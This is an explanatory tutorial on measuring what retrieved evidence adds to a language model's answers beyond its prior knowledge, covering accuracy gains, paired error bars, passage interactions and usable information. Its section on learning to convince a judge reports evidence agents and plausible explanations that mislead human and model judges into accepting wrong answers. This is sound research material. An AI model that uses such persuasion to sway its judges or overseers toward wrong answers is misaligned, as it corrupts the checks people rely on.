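# Measuring the marginal information that evidence gives a reader model beyond its prior knowledge

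## What does it mean for evidence to tell a reader model something new?

Many question-answering systems divide their work between finding text and reading it. The *reader model*, or reader, is a language model that receives a question and accompanying text and writes an answer. That text is the *evidence*, which may be retrieved passages, a few quoted sentences or an explanation. The *evidence selector* finds, chooses or writes the evidence, and may be a search engine, a second language model or the reader itself. In the most common arrangement, retrieval-augmented generation, a search engine fetches passages related to the question and the system adds them to the reader's input.

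People who build such systems need to know how much the evidence contributed so they can compare search methods and train selectors. A selector can learn from a score only if the score depends on what it selected. The evidence's contribution is hard to measure because the reader also has *prior knowledge*, meaning everything it can bring to the question from its trained weights before it sees any evidence.

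Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia. The selector returns an encyclopedia sentence that names Canberra as the capital, and the reader answers "Canberra". That matches the *gold answer*, the reference answer used for scoring, so the system gets full marks. A strong reader would have answered "Canberra" without the sentence, so the sentence changed nothing. A weaker reader might have said "Sydney", in which case the sentence corrected the answer. Both readers get the same score with the evidence.

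Current models are good at *closed-book* answering, which means answering from the question alone, without documents. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) found that GPT-5.2 answered 90.8% of the questions in TriviaQA, a trivia dataset, closed-book. If a selector attached harmless nonsense to every question, the model could still score about 90%. The size of this problem depends heavily on the dataset, since the model answered only 57.0% closed-book on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries.

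In *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.1-8B with and without twenty retrieved passages. On TriviaQA, the passages raised accuracy from 75.52% to 88.30%, a gain of about 13 points. On Natural Questions, they raised it from 36.24% to 58.12%, a gain of about 22 points. The passages therefore improved accuracy more on Natural Questions, even though the model's score with them was higher on TriviaQA.

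### Scores and probabilities

The strictest common score is *exact match*, which requires the reader's answer to equal a gold answer, ignoring differences in capitals and punctuation. A correct answer can therefore fail because of its wording. *s3* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a reader that names Barack Obama in a full sentence and scores zero because the gold answer is just the name. Ma and Hewitt's untrained GPT-OSS-20B scored 36.5% on TriviaQA by exact match, but 60.1% when a second model first extracted the answer from the response and the scorer then looked for a gold answer inside it. Evidence that only led a reader to give shorter answers could raise exact match without supplying any facts.

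Accuracy of any kind also depends only on the reader's final answer, while the reader's probabilities carry more detail. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its probability for a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it, as *CTRL-RAG* (2026) sets out for a model answering from retrieved documents. For a question *q*, evidence *e* and gold answer *y*, *p*(*y* | *q*) is the reader's probability for the gold answer from the question alone, and *p*(*y* | *q*, *e*) is its probability from the question and the evidence together.

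Products of many small numbers are awkward, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The *log-probability gain* from the evidence is

log *p*(*y* | *q*, *e*) − log *p*(*y* | *q*).

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the *bit*, and one bit means that the probability doubled. With natural logarithms the unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits. If the weaker reader gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.05 on its own and 0.40 with the encyclopedia sentence, the sentence has supplied 3 bits, or about 2.08 nats. Yet if "Sydney" still has a probability of 0.50, the reader's top answer is still Sydney and its accuracy has not moved. A strong reader that starts at 0.90 can gain at most 0.15 bits, however good the evidence. The gain can also be negative: evidence that drags 0.90 down to 0.45 costs one bit. (Conditional usable information, a more formal measure, rests on averages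 of such differences.)

As a first approximation, evidence tells a reader something new when it makes the gold answer more probable than the reader's prior knowledge alone did. Whether a passage is new therefore depends on both the passage and the reader.

### A separate reader or a search agent

Whether *p*(*y* | *q*) stays fixed depends on how developers build and train the system. Many now use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces an output and receives a number called the *reward*, and training adjusts the model's weights to make highly rewarded outputs more likely.

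Jiang and colleagues' s3 uses separate models for searching and answering. The searcher is trained to find and select documents, and the reader, a frozen model whose weights never change, answers from them. The searcher's reward is the reader's accuracy with the chosen documents minus its accuracy with the results of an ordinary search. Because the reader's prior knowledge stays the same throughout training, the team could compute the baseline score once and store it, and any later rise in the reader's score has to come from the documents.

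A *search agent* combines the roles of searcher and reader. In Jin, Zeng and colleagues' *Search-R1* (2025), a single model reasons, writes a search query, reads the results, searches again if needed and then answers, and its only reward is exact match. A rising score may mean that the model writes better queries, reads more carefully or recalls more from its own weights. Jiang and colleagues object to joint training because it makes real improvements in retrieval hard to isolate. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an extreme case in which two versions of an agent have the same exact-match accuracy, but one answers from what it finds by searching and the other skips the search and answers from memory. Only the first can be expected to cope with questions outside its training data. *REDSearcher* (2026) therefore tests agents with and without their tools, and several strong systems keep a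 substantial part of their accuracy without them.

An agent's prior knowledge can change as it trains, so one closed-book test before training is not enough to measure it. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded models only for correct closed-book answers and removed every test question that shared a fact with the training set. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 21.42% to 34.12% on Natural Questions. Given 256 attempts per question, the original model could usually produce the answers that the trained one gave in one attempt, so training had added few new facts and had mostly moved probability onto answers that the model already stored but rarely gave. In the notation above, training raised *p*(*y* | *q*) without supplying any evidence.

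How far this happens depends on the reward. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, a Qwen2.5-7B trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine averaged 31.4% over six datasets on a lenient accuracy measure, compared with 31.3% for the untrained model. Its exact-match score rose from 10.6% to 27.3%, so the training seems to have taught it formatting. Yang and colleagues used a language model to judge correctness and report only marginal gains from exact matching, so the two results may well be compatible.

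Experiments on actual search agents point the same way, but these agents' prior knowledge changed partly because their training was designed to change it. Wu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *MMSearch-R1*, found that after training, their agent answered more questions correctly without searching, but their reward penalised correct answers that had used a search. Chen, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement*, tried each training question with and without the search tool. Between the first 40 training steps and steps 201 to 240, the share of questions that the model could answer either way grew by 4.2 percentage points. Their method also trains the model directly on its correct answers without tools. *R1-Searcher++* (2025) is designed to make the agent memorise what it retrieves. It is harder to say how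 much an agent's prior knowledge changes when search is available and the reward depends only on correctness.

### Learning to convince a judge

The same difficulty appeared before search agents existed, in an experiment with human readers. *Finding Generalizable Evidence by Learning to Convince Q&A Models* (Perez, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2019) used RACE, a set of English exams for Chinese school students. Each item has a passage, a question and four options, and teachers wrote the wrong options to be plausible. The researchers first trained a question-answering model, the *judge*, to pick the right option from the full passage. They then assigned an *evidence agent* to each option, right or wrong. Each agent had to quote sentences from the passage that would lead the judge to choose its option when the judge saw those sentences instead of the passage.

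The agent for option *i* searched for the sentences *E* that maximised *p*(*i* | *E*, *Q*, *A*), the judge's probability for that option given *E*, the question *Q* and the list of options *A*. Trying every combination would have taken too long, so the agent repeatedly added the single sentence that raised this probability most. *Search agents* found that sentence by running the judge on every candidate. *Learned agents* were copies of BERT, an early pretrained language model, trained to predict the judge's response. Neither kind required labels for the correct option.

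People then acted as the judge on 100 test questions. They saw the question, the options and a single sentence, and the researchers collected five responses for each option that an agent defended. The table shows the share of responses that picked the agent's option.

| Sentence shown | Agent's option was right | Agent's option was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 15.8% | 25.0% |
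| From the best learned agent | 74.6% | 31.1% | 42.0% |
| Chosen by human annotators | 75.1% | 30.4% | 41.6% |

People who saw the one sentence quoted by the agent picked the right option 74.6% of the time. People who saw no sentence did so 52.5% of the time, about twice the rate of blind guessing, so the agent's sentence accounts for 22 points and the prior for the rest. Prior knowledge here includes exam technique. One question asked which of four statements about deserts was untrue, and the judge chose "There aren't any living things in the deserts" whichever sentence it saw. Perez and colleagues attribute this to the wording, since sweeping claims of that kind are usually false. Prior knowledge could also account for most of a model's score. A judge trained on short passages scored 44.1% when it read long ones in full, only 3.9 points more than the 40.2% scored by a model with no passage,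 where chance was 25%.

The column for wrong options is more troubling. A sentence from the best agent roughly doubled the rate at which people chose a wrong answer, from 15.8% to 31.1%, using genuine quotations from the passage. The rise was smaller in percentage points than the rise for right answers, but it also started from a much lower rate. The sentence multiplied the odds of choosing the agent's option by about 2.7 when the option was right and by about 2.4 when it was wrong, so by this rough measure the agents were nearly as persuasive for wrong answers as for right ones. *Moving* a reader is therefore different from *informing* it. A selector rewarded for raising the probability of an assigned answer learns to persuade, and whether the reader ends up better informed depends on whether the assigned answer is right.

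The judge sometimes shifted towards answers that the sentences it was shown did not support. On a question about a former name of Yueyang Tower, search agents moved it towards "Xianmei Tower" and "Sanzui Tower" with sentences that support neither name.

Putting the competing quotations side by side helped. People who read sentences from all four agents together, about three sentences instead of eighteen, answered up to 73.2% of the RACE questions correctly, compared with 82.3% with the full passage. The persuasion may not have contributed much, since people reached 69.7% with sentences picked only for their similarity to the question. Later studies of competing arguments were discouraging. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), which Perez co-authored, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people write convincing explanations for a right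 and a wrong option, but these did not help readers who had not seen the full text. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues found in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) that a second round of counter-arguments made no difference either.

Recent models can be swayed in the same way. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 models as judges that accept or reject a proposed answer. Adding a plausible explanation to a wrong answer lowered the rejection rate by an average of 12.7 percentage points, and a deliberately persuasive explanation had about the same effect (12.5 points). Judges accepted 36–39% of the answers they had labelled definitely incorrect when a plausible explanation was added, but only 10% when the explanation was empty, so the extra text alone does not explain the effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro and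 GPT-5.6 Luna were exceptions and rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations.

Perez and colleagues also tested whether evidence chosen for one judge worked on others, from simple word-matching programs to a larger BERT. Given sentences from the best learned agents, these other judges picked the agent's option over 46% of the time, against 25% with no evidence, so a good part of the effect carried over. Still, every agent was most convincing to its own target judge, especially the search agents. Human readers picked the best learned agent's option 42.0% of the time, compared with 38.4% for the search agent that queried the same judge directly. The researchers suspect that exhaustive search finds sentences that exploit a quirk of one judge, and that a model which has to predict the judge's reaction tends not to pick them.

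Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in four recent language models. For each model, they collected the passages that turned a wrong closed-book answer into a right one. Every model did best with its own collection, next best with passages that human annotators had marked as relevant, and worst with a collection built for another model. A model's own collection did best partly because the researchers chose those passages for having worked on that model. Collections built for another model did worst partly because they contain nothing on the questions that model could already answer, and the model reading them may have needed help with those questions.

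## What does the difference in accuracy with and without the evidence show?

The most direct way to measure what a passage added is to ask the reader the same question twice, once with the passage and once without it. For a reader *L*, a question *q* and a passage *d*, the *accuracy gain* is

Acc(*L*(*q*, *d*)) − Acc(*L*(*q*, ∅)).

Here *L*(*q*, *d*) is the reader's answer when it sees the passage, and *L*(*q*, ∅) is its closed-book answer. Acc is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, or the share of correct answers if the reader answers several times. Researchers sometimes replace the empty input with random passages or ordinary search results, which changes what the gain measures but not how it is calculated.

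With one answer per condition, the gain on a question can only be 1, 0 or −1. Most studies report the average over a dataset, and very different effects can produce the same average.

### Repaired and spoiled answers

A reader can answer a question correctly both with and without the evidence, or incorrectly both times. The evidence can also *repair* an answer that was wrong without it, or *spoil* one that was right. The table gives invented results for 1,000 questions.

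| | Right with evidence | Wrong with evidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without evidence | 560 | 40 (spoiled) | 600 |
| Wrong without evidence | 120 (repaired) | 280 | 400 |
| Total | 680 | 320 | 1,000 |

Accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.68. The 560 questions that the reader gets right both times add equally to both scores and drop out of the difference, and the 280 that it gets wrong both times add to neither. What remains is

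average gain = (repaired − spoiled) / *N* = (120 − 40) / 1,000 = 0.08.

The gain would also be 0.08 with 300 repaired answers and 220 spoiled ones. But a filter that prevented all the spoiling could then add up to 22 percentage points to accuracy, compared with at most 4 for the results in the table.

Evidence can correct many answers while spoiling many others. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) gave the model Llama 3.2 worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems, written by another model, Mistral. The solutions corrected 32 of Llama's wrong answers but made 114 of its right answers wrong, so its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When the models swapped roles, the solutions corrected 263 of Mistral's answers and spoiled 10, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. Llama's 16-point fall in accuracy does not show that the solutions corrected about two in five of the answers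 it had got wrong.

The two accuracies don't show how many wrong answers the evidence corrected or how many right answers it spoiled. Reitich reworked a published experiment in which GPT-4 revised its own answers and its score fell from 191 to 183 out of 200. That result is consistent with no corrected answers and 8 spoiled ones, with 9 corrected and 17 spoiled, or with anything in between. To get both counts, experimenters need to record whether the model answered each question correctly without the evidence and whether it did so with it.

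The counts also depend on how much the reader knew. Let *p* be closed-book accuracy, *c* the share of wrong answers that the evidence repairs and *γ* the share of right answers that it spoils. Then the average gain is

(1 − *p*)*c* − *pγ*.

In the table, *c* is 120/400 = 0.30 and *γ* is 40/600, or about 0.067. Suppose a stronger reader has the same two rates but a closed-book accuracy of 0.90. With the evidence, its accuracy changes by 0.10 × 0.30 − 0.90 × 0.067, a loss of about 3 points. At these rates, evidence lowers accuracy for any reader whose closed-book accuracy is above about 0.82. Two readers' average gains can therefore differ even when the evidence corrects their wrong answers and spoils their right ones at identical rates.

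Evidence can also lower a weak reader's accuracy if it changes enough right answers to wrong ones. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) tested a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B that answered only 18.5% of the questions correctly without retrieved passages. Adding the passages corrected 8.0% of its wrong answers but made 51.2% of its right answers wrong, so accuracy fell by about 3 percentage points. When Pandey supplied passages that contained the gold answer, accuracy rose by only 4.2 points.

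Whether retrieved passages raise or lower a model's accuracy can depend on the search engine and the scoring rule. Pandey's test was harsh. It searched about 2% of Wikipedia, found a passage containing the answer among the top five results for only 16.3% of questions, and scored by exact match. On 200 items from Natural Questions, Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 24.0% without retrieved passages to 17.5% with them. The same model gained 22 points on that dataset in the study by Zhang and colleagues, who searched all of Wikipedia and accepted any response that contained the gold answer.

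### How precise is the average?

The *standard error* of an average is the typical size of the error that comes from testing a sample of questions instead of all possible ones. The run with evidence and the run without it use the same questions, and a question that is easy in one run is usually easy in the other. An analyst who subtracts the scores question by question removes this shared variation. Each difference is 1 for a repaired answer, −1 for a spoiled one and 0 otherwise, so the paired standard error is

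√[((repaired + spoiled)/*N* − gain²) / *N*] = √[(0.160 − 0.0064) / 1,000] ≈ 0.012.

An analyst who treated the two runs as independent samples would get

√[(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.68 × 0.32) / 1,000] ≈ 0.021.

The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on each side, runs from about 0.056 to 0.104 with pairing and from 0.038 to 0.122 without. The gain of 0.08 is clear in both cases. A gain of 0.03, made up of 80 repaired answers and 50 spoiled ones, would be 2.6 standard errors from zero with pairing but only 1.4 without, so only the paired analysis would detect it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends pairing wherever two systems answer the same questions, since it requires no extra data. In the 1,000-question example, pairing narrows the interval about as much as tripling the number of questions would.

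Pairing helps less as the evidence changes more answers. If it makes 300 wrong answers right and 220 right answers wrong, the paired standard error is about 0.023, slightly larger than the unpaired one.

For small test sets, *McNemar's test* uses only the answers that changed and calculates how often a fair coin would split them at least that unevenly. In an example from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), a new method fixes eight of 20 problems and breaks one, and the other 11 don't affect the result. If fixes and breaks were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.9% of the time.

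All these calculations assume that the questions are independent. Reading-comprehension datasets often ask several questions about one passage, and a passage that confuses the reader may cause it to get them all wrong. Miller recommends calculating the standard error over groups of related questions. On DROP, a dataset of this kind, the grouped standard error of a model's score was about three times the ordinary one.

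### Noise on a single question

A language model normally samples its answers at random, so it may answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Suppose a passage raises the reader's success rate on one question from 0.30 to 0.50. If we sample one answer with the passage and one without, the passage will appear to turn a wrong answer into a right one 35% of the time (0.70 × 0.50) and a right answer into a wrong one 15% of the time (0.30 × 0.50). In the other half of trials, the passage will appear to make no difference.

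With *n* answers in each condition, the standard error of the difference is

√[(0.30 × 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.50) / *n*] = √(0.46 / *n*).

For a difference of 0.20 to equal two standard errors, √(0.46/*n*) must be 0.10, so *n* is 46 per condition, or 92 answers to a single question. Most developers would consider an effect of this size large, yet with that many answers the observed difference will still fall below two standard errors about half the time. Detecting the effect four times in five takes about 90 answers per condition. The same noise affects training that uses the gain on individual questions as a reward.

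Sampling also inflates the counts of repaired and spoiled answers. If the reader's success rate is 0.50 with or without a passage, a quarter of trials will look like repairs and another quarter like spoiling, even though the passage has no effect. These cancel in the average gain but remain in the separate counts. To check for this, one can run the closed-book condition twice and count the answers that change. Reitich made a similar comparison with 357 computer programs that already passed their tests. A model broke 28 when it revised them unaided and 100 when its input included helper material from another model, so not all 100 should be attributed to the material.

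Averaging over a dataset reduces the noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) divides the remaining noise into *data noise*, from the choice of questions, and *prediction noise*, from the sampling of answers. Sampling more answers per question reduces only the prediction noise, but Wang found that this was usually the larger part when comparing two models question by question. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by about 11 points to reach statistical significance in an unpaired test, by 8 points in a paired test, and by only 2 to 4 points if the experimenter also averages over many answers per question.

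The first few extra answers bring most of the benefit. In Miller's example, the success rates on different questions are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Sampling two answers per question instead of one cuts the variance of the average score by a third, and sampling four cuts it by half. No number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds, because the data noise remains.

Some experimenters set the *temperature*, which controls the randomness of the output, to zero, so that the model always picks its most probable next token. Zhang and colleagues did this to make their results reproducible. Miller advises against doing it to reduce noise, because it changes what the experiment measures. At temperature zero, a reader that gives the right answer to a true-or-false question a probability of 0.55 is always right, and one that gives it 0.45 is always wrong. In Miller's example, where the probabilities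 are evenly spread, this rounding triples the variance between questions, which resampling can't remove.

### What a right-or-wrong score discards

The same rounding can exaggerate or hide an effect. On a two-option question at temperature zero, a passage that raises the probability of the right answer from 0.49 to 0.51 raises accuracy from 0 to 1. In the Canberra example, the evidence made the gold answer eight times as probable, but the weaker reader's accuracy did not change. If the reader answers in a single token without reasoning first, Miller recommends using the probability of the correct token as the score, which shows how much the probability changed and eliminates the prediction noise.

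A gain of zero is also ambiguous because the reader may have been right both with and without the evidence, or wrong both times. If it was scored wrong both times, the passage may have been irrelevant, or the reader may have failed to use a good one. The reader may also have replaced a confident wrong answer with "I don't know", which many users would consider an improvement.

### Four readers with the same search results

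Zhang and colleagues counted a passage as useful to a reader only if supplying it alone corrected that reader's wrong answer. A passage that makes a correct answer wrong therefore gets the same label as one that has no effect.

In their account, a passage helps only if the reader has a gap in its knowledge, the passage is relevant to the question, and the reader can understand it. Relevance depends mainly on the question and the passage, but knowledge and comprehension vary between readers.

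They tested Llama 3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen3 on six datasets. Most questions in Natural Questions, TriviaQA and MS MARCO-FQA, a set of factual Bing queries, can be answered from one passage. HotpotQA and 2WikiQA contain *multi-hop* questions, which require the reader to combine several facts. In FEVER, the reader decides whether Wikipedia supports or refutes a claim. A search engine supplied 20 passages for each question, and the researchers tested each passage separately on each reader.

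For the three single-passage datasets, the comparison also includes results with passages chosen by human annotators. The table shows accuracy on Natural Questions. The last column uses the passages that proved useful to that reader model, drawn from both the search results and the human choices.

| Reader | No evidence | 20 search results | Human-chosen passages | Reader's own useful passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
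| Llama 3.1-8B | 36.2% | 58.1% | 70.5% | 80.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.7% | 58.4% | 67.3% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.4% | 60.7% | 71.6% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.5% | 64.1% | 73.6% | 82.2% |

The same search results raised accuracy by 22 points for Llama and 34 for Qwen3-8B, bringing the two readers to almost equal scores. Zhang and colleagues also reported accuracy separately for questions that each reader did and did not know, so we can calculate how many answers the search results changed in each direction. For Llama, the results changed 27.2% of all answers from wrong to right and 5.3% from right to wrong. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 37.1% and 3.4%.

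About half of Qwen3-8B's lead in repairs comes from having more wrong answers to repair. The rest comes from its higher repair rate, 49% of its wrong answers against 43% for Llama. The higher rate may mean that Qwen3-8B reads the evidence better, or that its wrong answers included easier questions, which Llama had answered correctly without the evidence.

Search results spoiled correct answers much more often on the multi-hop questions of 2WikiQA. With them, Llama gave wrong answers to 37% of the questions it had answered correctly alone, and correct answers to 25% of the rest.

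On all three single-passage datasets, readers scored 5 to 11 points lower with human-chosen passages than with their own. That is a strong result for the annotators, who knew nothing about the readers. A reader's own collection contains only passages that had already worked for that reader, so the last column is best understood as a ceiling. It is roughly how often a reader can answer correctly either without a passage or with at least one passage from the pool.

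The scores from exchanged collections are harder to interpret. Qwen3-8B scored 74.6% on Natural Questions with its own collection of useful passages, drawn only from the search results, and 55.0% with Llama's. Llama's collection has no passages for the 36% of questions that Llama could answer alone, and Qwen3-8B scored lower with it than with the unfiltered search results. On FEVER, where guessing should succeed about half the time, Qwen3-8B scored 97.1% with its own collection and 36.0% with Llama's. Missing passages seem more likely to explain this large gap than passages that only Llama could understand. A fairer test would compare the collections only on questions that neither reader could answer alone.

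Zhang and colleagues draw their evidence about comprehension from the human-chosen passages. Only about half of these counted as useful to the average reader on Natural Questions and MS MARCO-FQA, though some were excluded only because the reader already knew the answer. The useful passages had lower *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text. Zhang and colleagues infer that readers benefit from passages they can process easily. Perplexity is also lower when a model has been trained on similar text, so the finding does not fully separate comprehension from familiarity.

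### Predicting which passages will help

A working system has no gold answers, so it cannot test passages this way and has to predict which ones will help. Zhang and colleagues asked each reader to select passages that would be useful and contain information it lacked. They scored the selections by *F1*, which is high only when a selection includes most of the useful passages and few others. The best method for each reader had an average F1 between 50% and 54%. Readers also tended to select passages even when none were useful.

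Ranking the passages worked somewhat better. The score used, NDCG, reaches 100% when all the useful passages are at the top of the list. For Llama, the search engine's original order scored 52.3% on average over the six datasets. Ranking passages by how probable each one made a draft answer scored 61.3%, and Llama's own ranking, made with the draft in view, scored 60.4%. Ranking by the model's attention to each passage while answering scored 38.2%. However, better ranking had little effect on answers. With the top five passages, Llama's average accuracy was 57.5% using the original order and 59.1% using its own ranking.

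The selections were also barely specific to the reader. On Natural Questions, Llama scored 59.0% with passages it had selected itself and about 60% with passages selected by any of the Qwen models. The readers were mostly selecting passages relevant to the question for any reader.

*Preference Is Not Intervention* (2026), which varied the reader and held everything else fixed, offers an explanation for why selections transfer so well while the decision to reject everything goes wrong. Two readers can rank passages in the same order and still disagree about which of them help and which do harm. For example, three passages might change a weak reader's success rate by +0.40, +0.10 and +0.02, and a strong reader's by +0.05, −0.03 and −0.10. A ranking learned from one reader will work for the other, but the weak reader should see all three passages and the strong reader only the first. On this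 account, the predictable part of usefulness lies largely in the question, the evidence and the shared order.

An accuracy gain depends on both the evidence and the reader model. Developers who replace the reader therefore cannot assume that a gain measured with the old one still holds, even if the new reader would rank the passages in the same order.

### Why the gains of single passages do not add up

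Most systems give the reader several passages at once, and the gain from a set can be much larger or smaller than the sum of the gains from its members. Suppose a reader answers a question correctly 30% of the time, and either of two passages naming the answer raises this to 80%. Each passage alone adds 50 percentage points, so summing the gains would predict an impossible accuracy of 130%. With both passages, accuracy might be 82%, because the second repeats the first.

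Multi-hop questions can have the opposite pattern. Suppose the question is where a certain film's director was born. One passage names the director, and another gives the birthplace of a person with that name. The reader might answer correctly 5% of the time with neither passage, 8% with the first, 10% with the second and 85% with both. The separate gains add up to 8 percentage points, while the gain from both passages together is 80.

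*Retrieval as Traversal* (2026), which deals with the stored memories that AI agents retrieve, gives a formula for the difference. Applied to accuracy, the interaction between passages *i* and *j* is

Acc(both) − Acc(*i* only) − Acc(*j* only) + Acc(neither).

The result is −0.48 for the repeated answer, which indicates *redundancy*, and +0.72 for the film question, which indicates *complementarity*. Adding other passages can change these values, so a full account would require testing every combination.

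Passages can also interact negatively when they distract the reader without repeating anything. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, Llama scored 70.5% on Natural Questions with human-chosen passages, but 61.2% after the researchers added the 20 search results to them. On MS MARCO-FQA, adding the search results cut its accuracy from 60.3% to 41.4%. No one selected these passages based on Llama's answers, so this comparison avoids the problem with the readers' own collections.

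These interactions limit any method that tests passages separately, including the one Zhang and colleagues used. Their method would label both passages about the film director useless on most attempts. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and leave combinations of passages to future work. Most existing methods also test passages separately, according to *Beyond Relevance* (2026), a tutorial on retrieval for language models.

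Testing documents separately can still be informative. In *Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Salemi and Zamani (2024) gave a small reader each retrieved document alone, scored its answers and combined the scores into a rating for the whole list. They measured how well these ratings agreed with the reader's performance when it received all 50 documents, using a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. The correlation reached 0.53 on Natural Questions, compared with at most 0.22 for ratings based on human relevance labels. Agreement fell as the number of documents grew, which they attribute to the reader combining information across documents while the ratings assess each one separately.

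Removing one passage at a time from the full set does not solve the problem. If two passages repeat the same answer, removing either changes almost nothing, so both appear worthless even though the reader needs one of them. The *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing credit, averages a passage's contribution over every order in which the passages could be added. In the first example, a passage contributes 0.50 if it is added first and 0.02 if it is added second, so each receives 0.26, and the two shares add up to the true gain of 0.52. For the film question, the shares are 0.39 and 0.41. The shares divide the credit correctly, but a developer who saw only them could not tell that the film question requires both passages and the first example requires just one.

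The number of combinations also grows quickly as sources are added. *MaxShapley* (2025) makes the calculation manageable by breaking a finished answer into key points and crediting each point to the source that supports it best. This handles overlap well, but it measures how much each source supports that answer, not how much it improves the reader's accuracy.

Song and Lee (2026), in *Scoring a Set, Not Summing Passage Scores*, trained a model to score whole sets of passages for multi-hop questions. Thirty candidate passages form more than a billion possible sets, so their system builds promising sets one passage at a time and rescores the whole set at each step. In training, they ranked a set with all the necessary passages and one irrelevant passage above a set missing a necessary passage, reasoning that a reader can tolerate some extra text but cannot work out the answer when a step is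 missing. Scoring sets tended to have a larger advantage over scoring passages separately when fewer of the necessary passages were directly connected to the question. Combining the two kinds of score produced the best answers.

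## What is conditional usable information?

The log-probability gain compares two probabilities that one reader gives on one question. Describing a collection of questions requires an average of these gains and a rule for choosing the predictor that supplies the probabilities. Claude Shannon introduced an average of this kind to information theory in 1948.

Shannon's *entropy*, *H*(*Y*), measures uncertainty about an answer *Y*. It is the average of log₂ 1/*P*(*y*) over the answers that occur, where *P* is their true probability, so a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. *Conditional mutual information* is the uncertainty about the answer that evidence *E* removes once the question *Q* is known:

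*I*(*E*; *Y* | *Q*) = *H*(*Y* | *Q*) − *H*(*Y* | *Q*, *E*).

The problem is that the true probabilities describe an ideal reader, which draws every conclusion the text permits, however much computation that takes. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. If the messages are encrypted with RSA, a cipher whose encryption key is public, unlimited computation would recover the plain text. The encrypted messages therefore have as much Shannon information about the opponent's plans as the originals, but a reader with limited computation and no private key can use none of it.

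Shannon's measure can also be far too low. Suppose every question in a dataset has exactly one gold answer. The question then determines the answer, so *H*(*Y* | *Q*) is zero and no evidence can reduce it. The encyclopedia sentence about Canberra would provide 0 bits, even to the reader that answers "Sydney", and so would a worked solution to 391 × 437, since the product, 170,867, follows from the question. Shannon's formula therefore gives good evidence and nonsense the same value in most question answering.

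### Predictors from a stated family

Xu and colleagues replaced the ideal reader with a *predictive family*, *V*, the set of predictors that someone is allowed to use. Each predictor takes an input and returns a probability for every possible answer. The family might be all linear classifiers, or every network you can make by changing BERT's weights.

A predictor's *log loss* on one item is −log₂ of the probability it gave the correct answer. The loss is 0 for a probability of 1, 1 bit for 0.5 and 2 bits for 0.25. The *V-entropy* of the answer given an input *X* is the lowest average log loss that any member of the family can reach:

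*H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*) = min over *f* in *V* of the average of −log₂ *f*[*x*](*y*).

(Strictly it is an infimum, since a family may contain better and better predictors that approach a limit without reaching it.) The *usable information* in *X*, or *V-information*, is the amount by which the input lowers this loss, compared with an empty input ∅:

*I*ᵥ(*X* → *Y*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y* | ∅) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *X*).

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended the definition to several inputs. For a question and its evidence, the *conditional usable information* is

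*I*ᵥ(*E* → *Y* | *Q*) = *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *Q*) − *H*ᵥ(*Y* | *Q*, *E*).

Each term has its own best predictor, one for answering from the question alone and the other for answering from the question and the evidence.

If *V* contains every possible function, the result is Shannon's conditional mutual information. If *V* contains only linear predictors of a number, with errors that follow a bell curve of fixed width, the unconditional measure equals the *R*² of linear regression multiplied by the variance of the answer. Between these extremes, the choice of family can determine whether the evidence provides any usable information.

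Suppose the question gives the position of one light switch, up or down, the evidence gives the position of another, and the reader has to predict whether the two match. All four combinations are equally likely. Neither position alone helps predict the answer, but together they determine it, so the evidence provides 1 bit of usable information given the question for a model family that can compare the two positions. A linear classifier can only add up weighted inputs, and no such sum represents "match". It does best by assigning each answer a probability of 0.5 every time, so the evidence provides 0 bits for the linear family.

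SNLI, a dataset in which a model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither, shows this pattern in real data. We can treat the hypothesis as the question and the premise as the evidence. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2022) reports that BERT gained almost nothing from the premise alone, with averages between −0.02 and 0.03 bits for the three classes. It gained 0.55 to 0.59 bits from the hypothesis alone and 1.06 to 1.31 bits from both texts. Given the hypothesis, the premise therefore added 0.51 to 0.72 bits, depending on the class, which a test of the premise alone would have missed.

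### Why the average cannot be negative

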